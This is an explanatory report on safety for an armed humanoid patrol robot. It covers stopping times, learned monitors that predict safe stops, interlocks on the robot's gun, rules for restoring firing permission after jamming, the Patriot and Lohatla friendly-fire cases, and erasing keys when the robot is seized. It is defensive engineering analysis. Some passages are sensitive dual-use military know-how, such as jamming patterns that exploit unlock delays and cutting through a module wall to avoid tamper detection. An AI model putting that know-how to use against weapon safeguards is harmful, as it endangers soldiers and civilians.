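Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds. The slowest times in the table add up to that only if the wireless order takes 39 milliseconds. The system allows up to 192 milliseconds before a watchdog timer marks the link as lost, and an order that takes that long brings the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. In both cases, most of the delay comes from the robot's own movement.

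ISO 13855, a standard on the placing of protective equipment, converts the delay into a distance. It assumes that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and so covers 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds. The curtain must stand at least that far from the hazard, plus an allowance for how far someone can reach through before the beams detect them. That is already more than the shorter side of the cell, and a robot walking towards the curtain would need more room still. The paper presents its calculation as a bound, not a certified separation.

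Established methods can calculate how often a dangerous failure should occur in the stages before the stop order leaves the safety computer. The paper's example is an ordinary Siemens emergency stop, in which the last stage is two heavy switches that cut the power. The calculated rate for that whole system is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 136 million hours. In the humanoid cell, the last stage depends on the robot's software receiving the order and its balancing controller bringing it to a standstill. The onboard computer isn't safety-rated hardware, the balancing software is proprietary, and no standard covers the way a legged robot stops. Nobody has a failure rate for this stage, so there is no overall rate for the whole chain. This is the paper's "fail-passive gap".

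Balance also limits how quickly the robot can stop, because braking too hard may topple it. If the order to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still. Its balancing controller has to keep working after the stop, whereas a factory arm with its brakes on can stay in place even if its software crashes. The authors tentatively compare the halt to Category 1 but say they can't settle the classification without knowing whether and when the power goes off. For a robot that keeps standing under power, Category 2 seems the closer match.

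The cell passed a small test of lost communication. The test used four ways of breaking the link, including switching off the wireless access point and disconnecting an antenna, with three trials of each. The robot came to a stable stand all twelve times, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This result is useful for anyone worried about jamming, because the robot stopped without receiving an order. But twelve trials are far too few to show that falls are rare, and nobody pushed the robot or fed it false data during them. The paper leaves measuring the stopping distance at different speeds, and how often the system stops needlessly, to a later study.

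### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A fallback controller is of little use if it takes over when the robot is already bound to fall. Three of the Siemens authors had worked on this problem earlier in the year with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate, from moment to moment, whether a G1 could still stop safely. They define the value of a state *x*, which describes the robot's posture, motion and position, as a probability:

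*V*(*x*) = probability that the fallback, starting from *x*, reaches a stable pose within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or other safety violation on the way

This definition covers the whole path to the stop, so a robot that hits someone with its arm has failed even if it ends up standing. The chance of a safe stop also depends on the fallback used, so a better fallback would make more states safe to stop from. Engineers choose a minimum acceptable chance, called alpha. If alpha is 0.95, the robot may continue only while its estimated chance of a safe stop is at least 95 per cent. When the estimate falls below alpha, the monitor triggers a stop immediately, before the chance drops further.

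To learn these probabilities, the network needs examples of failed stops, which are dangerous and expensive to collect on a real robot. The robot was therefore recorded at work, its state at many moments was copied into a simulator, and the fallback was run from each one. Most stops succeeded and added little to the training. The paper's sampling method, PRISM, first trains a rough monitor on a few recordings. It then finds the regions where the monitor makes its largest errors, takes many more samples there and only a few elsewhere, and trains the monitor again. Each round also adds new recordings so that the sampling isn't confined to one region.

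The robot's task was to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and release it. The next table compares PRISM with sampling each recording at even intervals. The last two columns give the percentages of safe and unsafe states that each monitor classified correctly.

| Setting and method | Recordings | States labelled | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3 | 87.9 |
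| Simulation, even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4 | 78.3 |
| Simulation, even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8 | 89.2 |
| Real robot, PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0 | 94.1 |
| Real robot, even sampling | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2 | 88.7 |
| Real robot, even sampling | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3 | 93.3 |

PRISM recognised more of the unsafe states than sampling evenly did, for about the same number of simulated stops. With all 54 recordings in simulation, even sampling did slightly better than PRISM but needed about 70 per cent more stops. PRISM's main advantage is therefore that it needs fewer simulated stops, which matters if engineers have to retrain the monitor after every software update.

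On five real-robot recordings not used in training, the monitor missed about 6 per cent of the unsafe states and raised a false alarm on 30 per cent of the safe ones. A robot that stopped at every alarm would often stop unnecessarily. Sun and colleagues labelled the recorded states by replaying them in simulation, so the percentages seem to measure how well the monitor agreed with simulated stops, not how often a real G1 stayed on its feet. They left connecting the monitor to the robot's switching logic for future work.

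A stricter threshold misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. In one set of simulations, the strictest setting caught 99.4 per cent of unsafe states but recognised only 62 per cent of safe ones, while the loosest caught 81.5 per cent and recognised 98.9 per cent. The lowest alpha listed with these results gives the most cautious monitor, which is the opposite of what the paper's definition implies. The authors probably applied the alphas to a score that rises with danger.

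Sun and colleagues argue that catching over 99 per cent of unsafe states satisfies Safety Integrity Level 2, the second of four grades for industrial safety functions. That grade allows a function that acts only rarely up to one failure in 100 demands. But accuracy on states sampled from a simulator isn't the failure rate of a complete stop, which also depends on the sensors, the computer and the fallback. The Siemens paper of August, which has three of the same authors, makes the more defensible claim that such a monitor gives probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee.

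Ground friction also made a large difference. Raising it in simulation cut the share of unsafe states that the monitor caught from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent, because a foot that can't slip slightly may trip the robot during a hard stop. Changes in joint damping and motor response had little effect. An army would therefore want to repeat the study on the surfaces its robots will cross. It would also need to include shoves and false sensor readings, since the study covered one task in a known space, with three cameras tracking the robot's position.

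### Safe states for different bodies

Standing suits a humanoid that has to stop quickly, but it requires power and a working balance controller for as long as the robot stands. Sitting takes longer and may leave the robot in somebody's way, but a seated robot can't fall far. Agility's newest robot, the Digit 5, stops or sits if necessary to avoid colliding with people nearby, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). For the patrol robot, standing briefly and then sitting is probably best, because an enemy can push over a standing robot, and jamming may last longer than the battery.

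A wheeled robot can usually stop safely by braking. Spring-applied brakes, which close when the power fails, can hold it on a moderate slope without software, much as they hold a factory arm in position. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are less predictable near people and pose a greater safety risk than similar machines on wheels. A buyer who doesn't need a robot to climb stairs or rubble can avoid much of the fail-passive gap by choosing wheels or tracks. Braking can still be wrong on a road or a railway crossing, or when the robot is carrying a casualty under fire.

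An aircraft can't stop and wait for help unless it can hover, and then only until its battery runs down. Its usual choices are to loiter, return to base, land or terminate the flight, for example by shutting down the engine. Loitering gives a lost radio link time to recover but requires fuel and reliable positioning. Returning to base also requires navigation and may lead an enemy there. Landing requires clear ground and may let someone nearby take the aircraft. Termination destroys or damages the aircraft and is safe only where the wreckage can't hit anyone, so designers normally reserve it for an aircraft that might otherwise leave its permitted area.

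*Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2026) reports a flight test of a device that decides without a human whether to terminate a flight. The device is intended for missile trials, where a missile that strays off course could kill people outside the range. On 13 September 2025, the test team flew it on a crewed NASA aircraft, which let them check its commands without destroying anything. The device issued termination commands when the aircraft crossed set boundaries and when the team simulated a loss of satellite navigation. It also switched itself off after passing a set point, as its rules required.

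On a test range, ending the flight after a prolonged loss of navigation is sensible, since a missile that can't determine its position could go anywhere. In combat, the same rule would let an enemy use a jammer to bring down an aircraft. The device also relies on satellite positions to detect a boundary crossing, so a convincing false signal could keep it from acting. Agte and colleagues describe a simulated loss of the signal but no test with a false signal.

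### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

ISO, the international standards organisation, is preparing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots that have to balance. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, and ISO had opened a consultation on it. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers machines with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes robots with two or four legs and wheeled robots that balance.

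The patrol robot would fit this description, but the draft standard wouldn't apply to it. The draft covers industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it lists military robots as an example of non-industrial use. It also excludes airborne robots and extreme climates. An army could use its rules on balance and stopping, but would have to write its own rules for jamming, capture and weapons.

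## Locking the weapon and deciding when to unlock it

A robot that has stopped safely can still shoot. If jamming makes the patrol robot sit down in a street, its gun remains a danger until a lock prevents it from firing. Designers can put the lock in the weapon's moving parts, in its firing circuit or in software. They also have to decide what will unlock it.

### Mechanical safe-and-arm devices

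The oldest rules for weapon locks concern fuzes, the devices that set off the explosive in a shell, bomb or missile. A fuze must stay harmless during storage and transport and become live only after launch. Many fuzes contain a safe-and-arm device, which keeps a solid barrier between a small, sensitive charge and the main explosive. If a jolt sets off the small charge too early, the barrier stops the explosion from reaching the main explosive.

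Up to the First World War, most fuzes relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads tended to go off unintentionally, according to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association. In the Second World War, fuzes began to require two independent environments before arming. An environment here is a physical condition that a munition meets when fired, such as acceleration in the gun barrel or the spin from the barrel's grooves. A shell that falls off a lorry gets a jolt, but it doesn't spin as a fired shell does.

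The American fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, still works this way. An older edition, reproduced on the website EMILSpec, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintentional arming by itself. Different environments must release them. The current edition is the US military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017). NDIA slides on that revision also call for a fault-tree analysis, which traces the combinations of faults that could lead to an accident, and for tests with safety features deliberately defeated.

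Under NDIA guidelines, two features are independent only if the failure or subversion of one leaves the other working. They must also sense different environments. Velocity and acceleration don't count as different, because a body gains velocity by accelerating, so one strong push could satisfy both features.

An army can't simply apply the fuze standard to a robot's gun, because the gun fires cartridges and has no launch to sense, but the principle still applies. The patrol robot could have a steel bar that blocks the firing pin, and a spring that pushes the bar into place when the power fails. The bar would move aside only if a soldier had turned a key on the robot's back and a separate position sensor placed the robot inside its permitted area. A false navigation signal can't turn the key, but the soldier turns it before the patrol and leaves it turned, so of the two checks, only the position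 sensor can lock the gun during the patrol.

### Electrical interlocks

An interlock lets a machine do something only while a condition holds. A microwave oven has one that cuts the power when someone opens the door. On the patrol robot, the interlock could be two switches in series in the gun's firing circuit that spring open when they lose power. Current reaches the trigger only when both switches are closed, so a broken wire or a flat battery stops the gun from firing.

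Fuzes that arm electrically follow a similar rule. The text on EMILSpec requires at least two independent energy interrupters, each controlled by its own safety feature. They must prevent arming until the fuze has verified a proper launch and a set delay has passed. The fuze must also be unable to arm if any or all of the interrupters are missing or faulty, so damage to them can't unlock the weapon.

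Cutting the power supply isn't always enough, because a circuit can store energy. The older edition of the fuze standard, EMILSpec's *MIL-STD-1316E*, requires an electrically initiated fuze to get rid of its firing energy within 30 minutes of a failure. That seems too long for a ground robot, since a medic or a child might walk up to it a minute after it stops.

### Firing permission in software

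A software lock can use more information than a switch can, including the time, the robot's position, the operator's last order and the kind of target. It is also easy to change. Its weakness is that it often runs on the same computer as the programs it is supposed to restrain.

NDIA's *Fuze Safety Design Quiz* describes a proposed fuze that would begin to arm when the missile's guidance processor confirmed that a sensor had measured 10 g of acceleration for 8 seconds. The quiz rejects this arming condition for several reasons, the most convincing of which is that the fuze doesn't sense the acceleration itself. If the guidance processor crashed or an attacker corrupted it, the fuze would have no independent evidence of the acceleration. A robot has the same defect if its gun unlocks whenever a trained model classifies something as a valid target.

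A lock outside the learned software gives a tester much stronger evidence than any assurance from that software, which is only another output of the model. A lock with two switches has four combinations of open and closed, and a tester can try them all. The tester can then replace the robot's computer with a box that sends the locked gun a hundred fire commands a second. If the gun doesn't fire, no output the learned software could send over the same wires would fire it either. The result still holds after software updates, as long as nobody changes the wiring.

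Suppose that, under attack, the learned software wrongly orders the gun to fire in one patrol in 1,000, and that the external lock fails in one patrol in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, the gun fires by mistake in one patrol in 10 million. But if the learned software can open the lock, the same fault may both open it and order the gun to fire, which would raise the probability back to one in 1,000. A tester should therefore find out everything that can open a lock before counting it as protection, and should not count it while it is open.

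### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood 20 metres apart and fired at ground targets up to 2 kilometres away. Their crews had set them to manual, aimed them and clamped the barrels. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, it swung all the way to the left and fired a burst along the line of guns.

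Accounts of the burst differ. Lekota's written statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, but that would require one barrel to fire at least 120 rounds a second, which isn't believable for a cannon of that size. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds.

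Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and a new operational test before the army accepted the guns again. According to Engelbrecht, the board and the police ruled out a software fault and human negligence.

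Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for the air defence artillery in the 1990s, disagreed. Before the findings came out, he told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials and knock down the steel poles meant to restrain it. He suspected software faults and missing interlocks. After the findings, he told Engelbrecht that the end-stops, which keep a gun within a set arc, appeared to have been missing. He said they would also have cut the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems.

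The sheared pins on other guns are good evidence for the board's explanation. But they don't refute Young's point about end-stops, because the gun could have started swinging when a pin broke and kept going because end-stops were missing. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, asked a similar question in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, which notes that the gun also had static pins to limit its firing area. The full report was still unpublished under the next defence minister, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

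A software firing permission would not have prevented these deaths, because the crew had permission to shoot and the gun was in manual mode. An end-stop strong enough to hold the gun would probably have saved the soldiers. An interlock that cut the firing circuit as soon as the barrel left its arc might also have saved them, if the trigger fired the burst.

That last condition matters because of another theory from the first week. Jim O'Halloran, an air defence expert at the publisher Jane's, suggested in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) that a jammed shell had fired, set off other ammunition and spun the turret. A firing circuit can't stop ammunition that ignites without it. The board's findings point to a different cause, but anyone designing a robot's weapon mount should allow for both kinds of accident. A useful test for the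 patrol robot would be to disconnect the drive that turns the gun, push the barrel out of its arc by hand and check that the circuit opens.

### Getting permission back

Once a robot has locked its gun under attack, someone has to decide what will unlock it. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, proposed a rule in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point. His example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target. It loses its data link, its navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its view, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then it receives a single clean position update. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, it restores full permission at once, and an enemy who controls the interference can decide when the weapon is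 live.

When the evidence for unlocking a weapon hovers around a threshold, the weapon can switch repeatedly between locked and unlocked, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. To avoid this, Oktenli makes the rule asymmetric, so that permission contracts immediately and recovers slowly. Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, which keeps it from switching every few seconds.

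The proposal begins with a list of the evidence each action requires. The patrol robot might need only working leg sensors to walk, but a confirmed position, a clear camera view and a live radio link to fire. If it loses any item required for an action, it immediately loses permission for that action. To regain permission, the robot would need good evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, new input from the operator, or some combination of these. Oktenli doesn't set one waiting time for every weapon, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians.

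He also ties each permission to the evidence it was based on. Suppose the operator approves firing at an armed man beside a wall, and smoke then hides him for four seconds. When the camera finds a man beside the wall again, he may be someone else, so the approval no longer counts. Oktenli would also cancel an approval if the navigation solution, the software model or the sensor frame changed before firing. Taken literally, the last condition would make firing almost impossible, because a camera produces a new frame many times a second. A programme would have to define how large a change cancels an approval.

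Finally, testers would attack the recovery rule and plot the robot's permissions over time. Pentagon policy already requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to end the engagement or ask its operator, and a newer manual, 5000.101, directs testers to use electronic attack and explore degraded states. According to Oktenli, neither makes permissions over time a standard measurement. His article reports no trial of the rule. To address the worry that jamming could disarm robots at will, he would remove only the permissions whose evidence has failed, so a robot barred from firing could still navigate, watch and relay data.

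### Interference that comes and goes

Suppose an enemy repeatedly jams the patrol robot for 8 seconds and then stops for 2. The robot's evidence is good only in the gaps, and its gun locks the moment jamming begins. If the gun unlocks on the first good reading, it is live for 2 seconds in every 10, and the enemy chooses when. If the rule requires 5 seconds of unbroken good evidence, the count returns to zero after 2 seconds each time, so the gun never unlocks.

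For any such pattern, the live time in each cycle is the gap minus the required waiting time, or zero if the gap is shorter. The next table shows the results for other ten-second cycles.

| Clear time in every 10 seconds | Live per minute, unlocking on first good reading | Live per minute, unlocking after 5 good seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 12 seconds | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 0 |
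| 7 seconds | 42 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 9 seconds | 54 seconds | 24 seconds |

An enemy who learns the waiting time can get 12 live seconds a minute again by leaving longer gaps between interruptions. But this leaves the radio link clear for most of the minute, which gives the operator time to notice and intervene. Designers could also require the operator's approval after, for example, three interruptions in a minute, however good the evidence looks.

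The calculation depends on the gun locking at once. In the earlier example of graceful degradation, the patrol robot cancelled its firing permission only after its radio had been dead for two seconds. With that delay, a robot that unlocks on the first good reading can fire during the first two seconds of each new burst of jamming as well as during the gap, which doubles the total to 24 seconds a minute. Bursts shorter than two seconds would never lock the gun. The delay spares the operator many needless lockouts, but a tester has to look for jamming patterns that exploit it.

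The drawback of the five-second rule is that the gun also stays locked for 5 seconds after the jamming has really ended. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time. The wait is probably worth it on a street with civilians, but for a gun that protects troops from drones, it could mean losing those troops. The army therefore has to set the waiting time for each mission and test that setting. A tester could vary the length of the gaps, record the permission state ten times a second and add up how long the gun was unlocked without the evidence its rule requires.

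### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it considers hostile. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also failed to answer the electronic query used to tell friend from foe, most likely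 because of a power fault that its cockpit didn't show. The Patriot crew had no codes for a second, unencrypted form of the query, and some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. US Central Command found that they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). An ordinary weapon lock would have made no difference, because the people authorized to open it believed a missile was coming at them. Requiring the evidence to persist before firing might have saved the Tornado, but the delay could have killed the Patriot crew if the missile had been real. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight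 path changed.

After this loss, commanders added a lock, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot since the 1970s, writes that radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. A battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for a target that didn't exist, found an American F/A-18 and destroyed it.

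The lock held until the officer's order opened it. The same command prepared the launcher and released the weapon, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. A separate firing command would probably have prevented the launch, unless someone had given it because of the same false track. A rule requiring a second sensor to confirm the track might also have prevented it. Oktenli's principle of tying permission to evidence applies to the missile in flight too, since the aircraft it hit was not the object that had justified the launch.

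The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely. The board criticised the system's largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust its software, and it recommended more control by operators.

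But operators can provide only limited protection. Hawley argues that people are bad at watching an automatic system for hours and then stepping in within a minute, and that an inadequately trained crew makes the system fully automatic in practice. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, puts much of the blame on development processes that let operators comment only when major changes had become too expensive. It quotes Hawley's complaint that an insect landing on one early Patriot interface could change the settings. New approval from the operator is therefore a good condition for unlocking a gun only if the operator has reliable information, enough time and a control that works as labeled.

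A more recent case supports this caution. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified an American jet and shot it down. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit and minutes then passed without orders. People with authority to fire also need a quick way to withdraw it.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force imposed a much stricter lock, barring Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised the shot. The units fired no more missiles during the campaign. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so the order effectively put Patriot out of action. Luckily, Hawley adds, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop.

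## Erasing keys when a robot is seized or tampered with

After a robot has stopped and locked its gun, an enemy can still carry it off and read its data. The patrol robot's radio keys are the most urgent loss, because until the unit changes them, the enemy may be able to listen to its messages or send orders that other robots accept. Maps and mission data show where the robot was going and often where the troops who sent it are. Its logs show where it has been, so someone who reads a month of them can work out which streets the unit patrols and when.

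Trained model weights, the numbers that determine how a learned model behaves, may stay valuable the longest. An enemy who copies the patrol robot's image classifier can run it on his own computers and look for things it misclassifies, and the army can't correct those mistakes by changing a key.

Zeroization is the deliberate erasure of cryptographic keys and other secrets so that nobody can recover them. A typical key is 32 bytes long, and a chip can overwrite it almost instantly. But if the patrol robot stores 200 gigabytes of data on a drive that writes 500 megabytes a second, overwriting the data takes 400 seconds, and a thief could pull the drive out before then. Designers can avoid this delay by encrypting the drive and keeping its key in a protected chip, because erasing that key makes everything on the drive unreadable. The robot must also clear its working memory, which holds its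 model weights unencrypted while it uses them.

### What FIPS 140-3 requires

The best-known public rules for protecting keys are in FIPS 140-3, an American government standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), taking the technical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. It applies to cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that store keys and use them inside a defined boundary. On the patrol robot, the module might be a single chip or the whole radio. Independent laboratories test each module against one of four security levels, summarised in the chip maker AMD's guide *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024).

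| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Also shows signs of tampering and hides the inner workings from view |
| 3 | Also has a strong enclosure, and detects and responds to tampering at removable covers and doors |
| 4 | Detects and responds to tampering anywhere on the enclosure |

Level 2 does little for a seized robot, because a broken seal is useful only to an owner who gets the robot back. From Level 3 up, the module should erase all its unprotected secrets as soon as it detects tampering. A thief might still avoid setting off a Level 3 response by cutting through a wall of the module instead of lifting its cover. Level 4 is meant to prevent this, and an early draft, NIST (2009), recommended it for "physically unprotected environments", which would include a street where a robot has just fallen over.

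Erasure can fail. *Tidying Up*, an engineering blog post about chips that store secrets in tiny fuses, explains that the standard requires a module to overwrite secrets with zeros, ones or random data. Blowing fuses takes a lot of charge, so the chip has to blow them a few at a time, and a small fraction may not blow. If the power fails partway through, some secrets will still be readable, so the chip needs a reliable way to check whether erasure has finished. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* treats erasure by procedure, in which a person carries out the steps, as a Level 1 matter, but this method would be useless on a robot whose operator is two kilometres away.

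This standard covers sensitive but unclassified information, so an army needs a different approval for a radio with classified keys. NIST also warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". A robot with a Level 4 chip could still keep its maps on a separate, unencrypted drive. AMD's chips can accept tamper signals from elsewhere in a machine, but the machine's manufacturer has to connect those signals and supply the enclosure.

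Buyers should also check which version of FIPS 140 a certificate refers to. According to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, the remaining certificates for the previous version, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026. NIST advises against using that list for procurement.

### Testing a seizure

Little published guidance exists for testing how a whole robot responds when someone seizes or tampers with it. ISO/IEC (2015) surveys physical attacks on cryptographic hardware and offers advice on tamper protection. BSI, the British standards body, lists a document on testing modules in the field, but it covers only the modules. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 100 studies relevant to humanoid security, found that hardware research typically examines single devices without considering how an attack on one could give an attacker access to the rest of the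 robot.

An army therefore has to design most of these tests itself. The tester starts a clock when someone first interferes with the robot, and notes when the robot detects the interference and when it finishes erasing. Sensors on the legs and the firing circuit show whether the body and weapon stay safe in the meantime. Afterwards, specialists try to read the memory, because a message reporting a complete erasure may be wrong. The next table gives invented targets for the patrol robot, with both times measured from the first interference.

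| Interference | Detect within | Erase within | What may stay readable | Body and weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking its path | 3 seconds | No erasure | Everything, if someone then defeats the case | Stops pushing, locks gun |
| Throwing a net over it | 2 seconds | 30 seconds, unless the operator cancels | Nothing secret | Stops legs, locks gun |
| Toppling it | 0.5 seconds | No erasure unless someone then handles it | Everything, if someone then defeats the case | Stops legs, locks gun |
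| Lifting it | 1 second | 10 seconds, unless the operator cancels | Nothing secret | Stops legs, locks gun |
| Covering its sensors | 2 seconds | No erasure | Everything, if someone then defeats the case | Slows, sits, locks gun |
| Opening its case | 0.02 seconds | 0.1 seconds | Nothing secret | Sits, locks gun |
| Removing its power | 0.01 seconds | 0.06 seconds | Nothing secret | Collapses, spring locks gun |

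Blocking the robot's path or covering its sensors doesn't justify an erasure by itself, because a parked car or a muddy puddle can do either by accident. Lifting is harder to judge. The robot's own soldiers lift it into a lorry after every patrol, so they need a way to cancel the erasure. If jamming blocks the cancellation, the robot erases its keys. This is the right default when an enemy has the robot, though it will sometimes inconvenience the robot's own unit.

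A tester should also try opening the case in two ways, by unscrewing the main access panel and by cutting through somewhere else. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a Unitree G1, the small humanoid in the Siemens stopping tests, and found that the chest plate was the main way in to its computer and power systems. On a robot built like that, a switch under the plate would detect someone who unscrewed the plate but could miss someone who cut through the back.

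Removing the power is the hardest test because the robot has to erase its keys with whatever energy it has left. Suppose erasing takes 50 milliseconds at 2 watts, or 0.1 joules. A 10-millifarad capacitor charged to 5 volts stores ½ × 0.01 × 5², or 0.125 joules, but if the chip stops working below 3 volts, it can use only 0.08 joules of that. Erasure then stops after 40 milliseconds, with a fifth of the work still to do. Testers should repeat this test in the cold and with worn parts, since both can reduce the energy available.

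### Stopping before erasing

The secrets that a module protects include both radio keys and the data it uses to check an operator's identity, according to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the newest edition of the international standard. Without that data, the robot can't verify a stop command. Locking the gun before the erasure therefore isn't enough, because if a damaged case triggers the erasure while the robot is running, the operator's stop button may no longer work.

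The simplest answer is to stop the legs before erasing as well. Stopping from top speed takes about 1.4 seconds, which is too slow to meet the targets in the table if someone opens the case or cuts the power while the robot is moving. The robot could instead erase its network keys at once and keep a separate stop key until it is still. If every robot has a different stop key, an enemy who recovers one can use it only to stop the robot he has already caught.

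After the erasure, the robot could obey any stop command, genuine or forged, and refuse every command to move or fire until a soldier loads new keys by hand. A forged stop command would then have no effect, because the robot would already have stopped. To test this, the army could trigger an erasure while the robot is moving at full speed, with its gun unlocked and unloaded, and send a stop command at a different moment in each run. The robot fails if it ignores the command while its legs are moving, or if the gun is unlocked at any point after the stop key has been erased.

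### Keeping evidence for an inquiry

Erasing the logs protects the unit's routes but may destroy evidence that an accident inquiry needs. The board that investigated the Lohatla shooting could examine broken parts, but if learned software makes a robot fire at the wrong person, the logs may be the only record of what the robot detected and who, if anyone, gave permission. An operator could also erase the logs to hide a mistake.

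Public-key encryption resolves much of this conflict. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it. The robot carries the public key, and the private key stays at headquarters. For each section of the log, the robot creates a new key, encrypts the section with it, encrypts that key with the public key, and erases the unencrypted copy of the key. The army can read all the logs if it recovers the robot, but an enemy who opens it can't. The robot doesn't need to erase the public key, which NIST's 2009 draft excludes from the secrets that a module has to protect.

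If the robot encrypts its log in one-minute sections, a seizure may destroy up to the last minute of evidence, which an inquiry probably needs most. One-second sections would reduce that loss. If the enemy keeps the robot, however, the army never gets the logs back. Before erasing its radio keys, the robot could transmit a short summary of the state of the gun, the last firing command and the reason for the erasure, but jamming might block it. An armed robot may therefore have to send these records throughout the patrol, even though the transmissions make it easier to find.

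### False erasures on rough ground

If a robot erases its keys too readily, a jolt from a pothole can trigger the erasure and disable it. Suppose the patrol robot makes 1,000 patrols, takes 20 hard jolts on each, and is captured by the enemy five times in total. Its tamper sensor has three possible settings.

| Setting | False alarms | Seizures missed | False erasures in 1,000 patrols | Missed seizures in 1,000 patrols |
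|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1 knock in 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 1 knock in 10,000 | 10% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Insensitive | 1 knock in 100,000 | 40% | 0.2 | 2 |

Changing from the medium setting to the sensitive one prevents 0.4 missed seizures and causes 18 more false erasures, or 45 for each additional seizure caught. This may be worthwhile if one captured key gives access to the whole network, but probably not if the unit can block a lost robot within a minute. A false erasure can also leave the robot stranded without a radio and lead to its capture. An enemy who learns that a shove triggers the erasure can disable robots by throwing stones at them. The sensitive setting would score better on a test that counted only missed seizures, because the test would leave out the harm done by false erasures.

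A better design matches the response to the strength of the evidence. After a hard knock, the robot can lock its gun, sit down and alert its operator, then undo these steps if nothing else happens. It erases its keys only on stronger evidence, such as an open case. The earlier sections' rule of reacting quickly and recovering slowly works for a gun because a soldier can unlock it by radio, but replacing an erased key usually requires someone to walk out to the robot.

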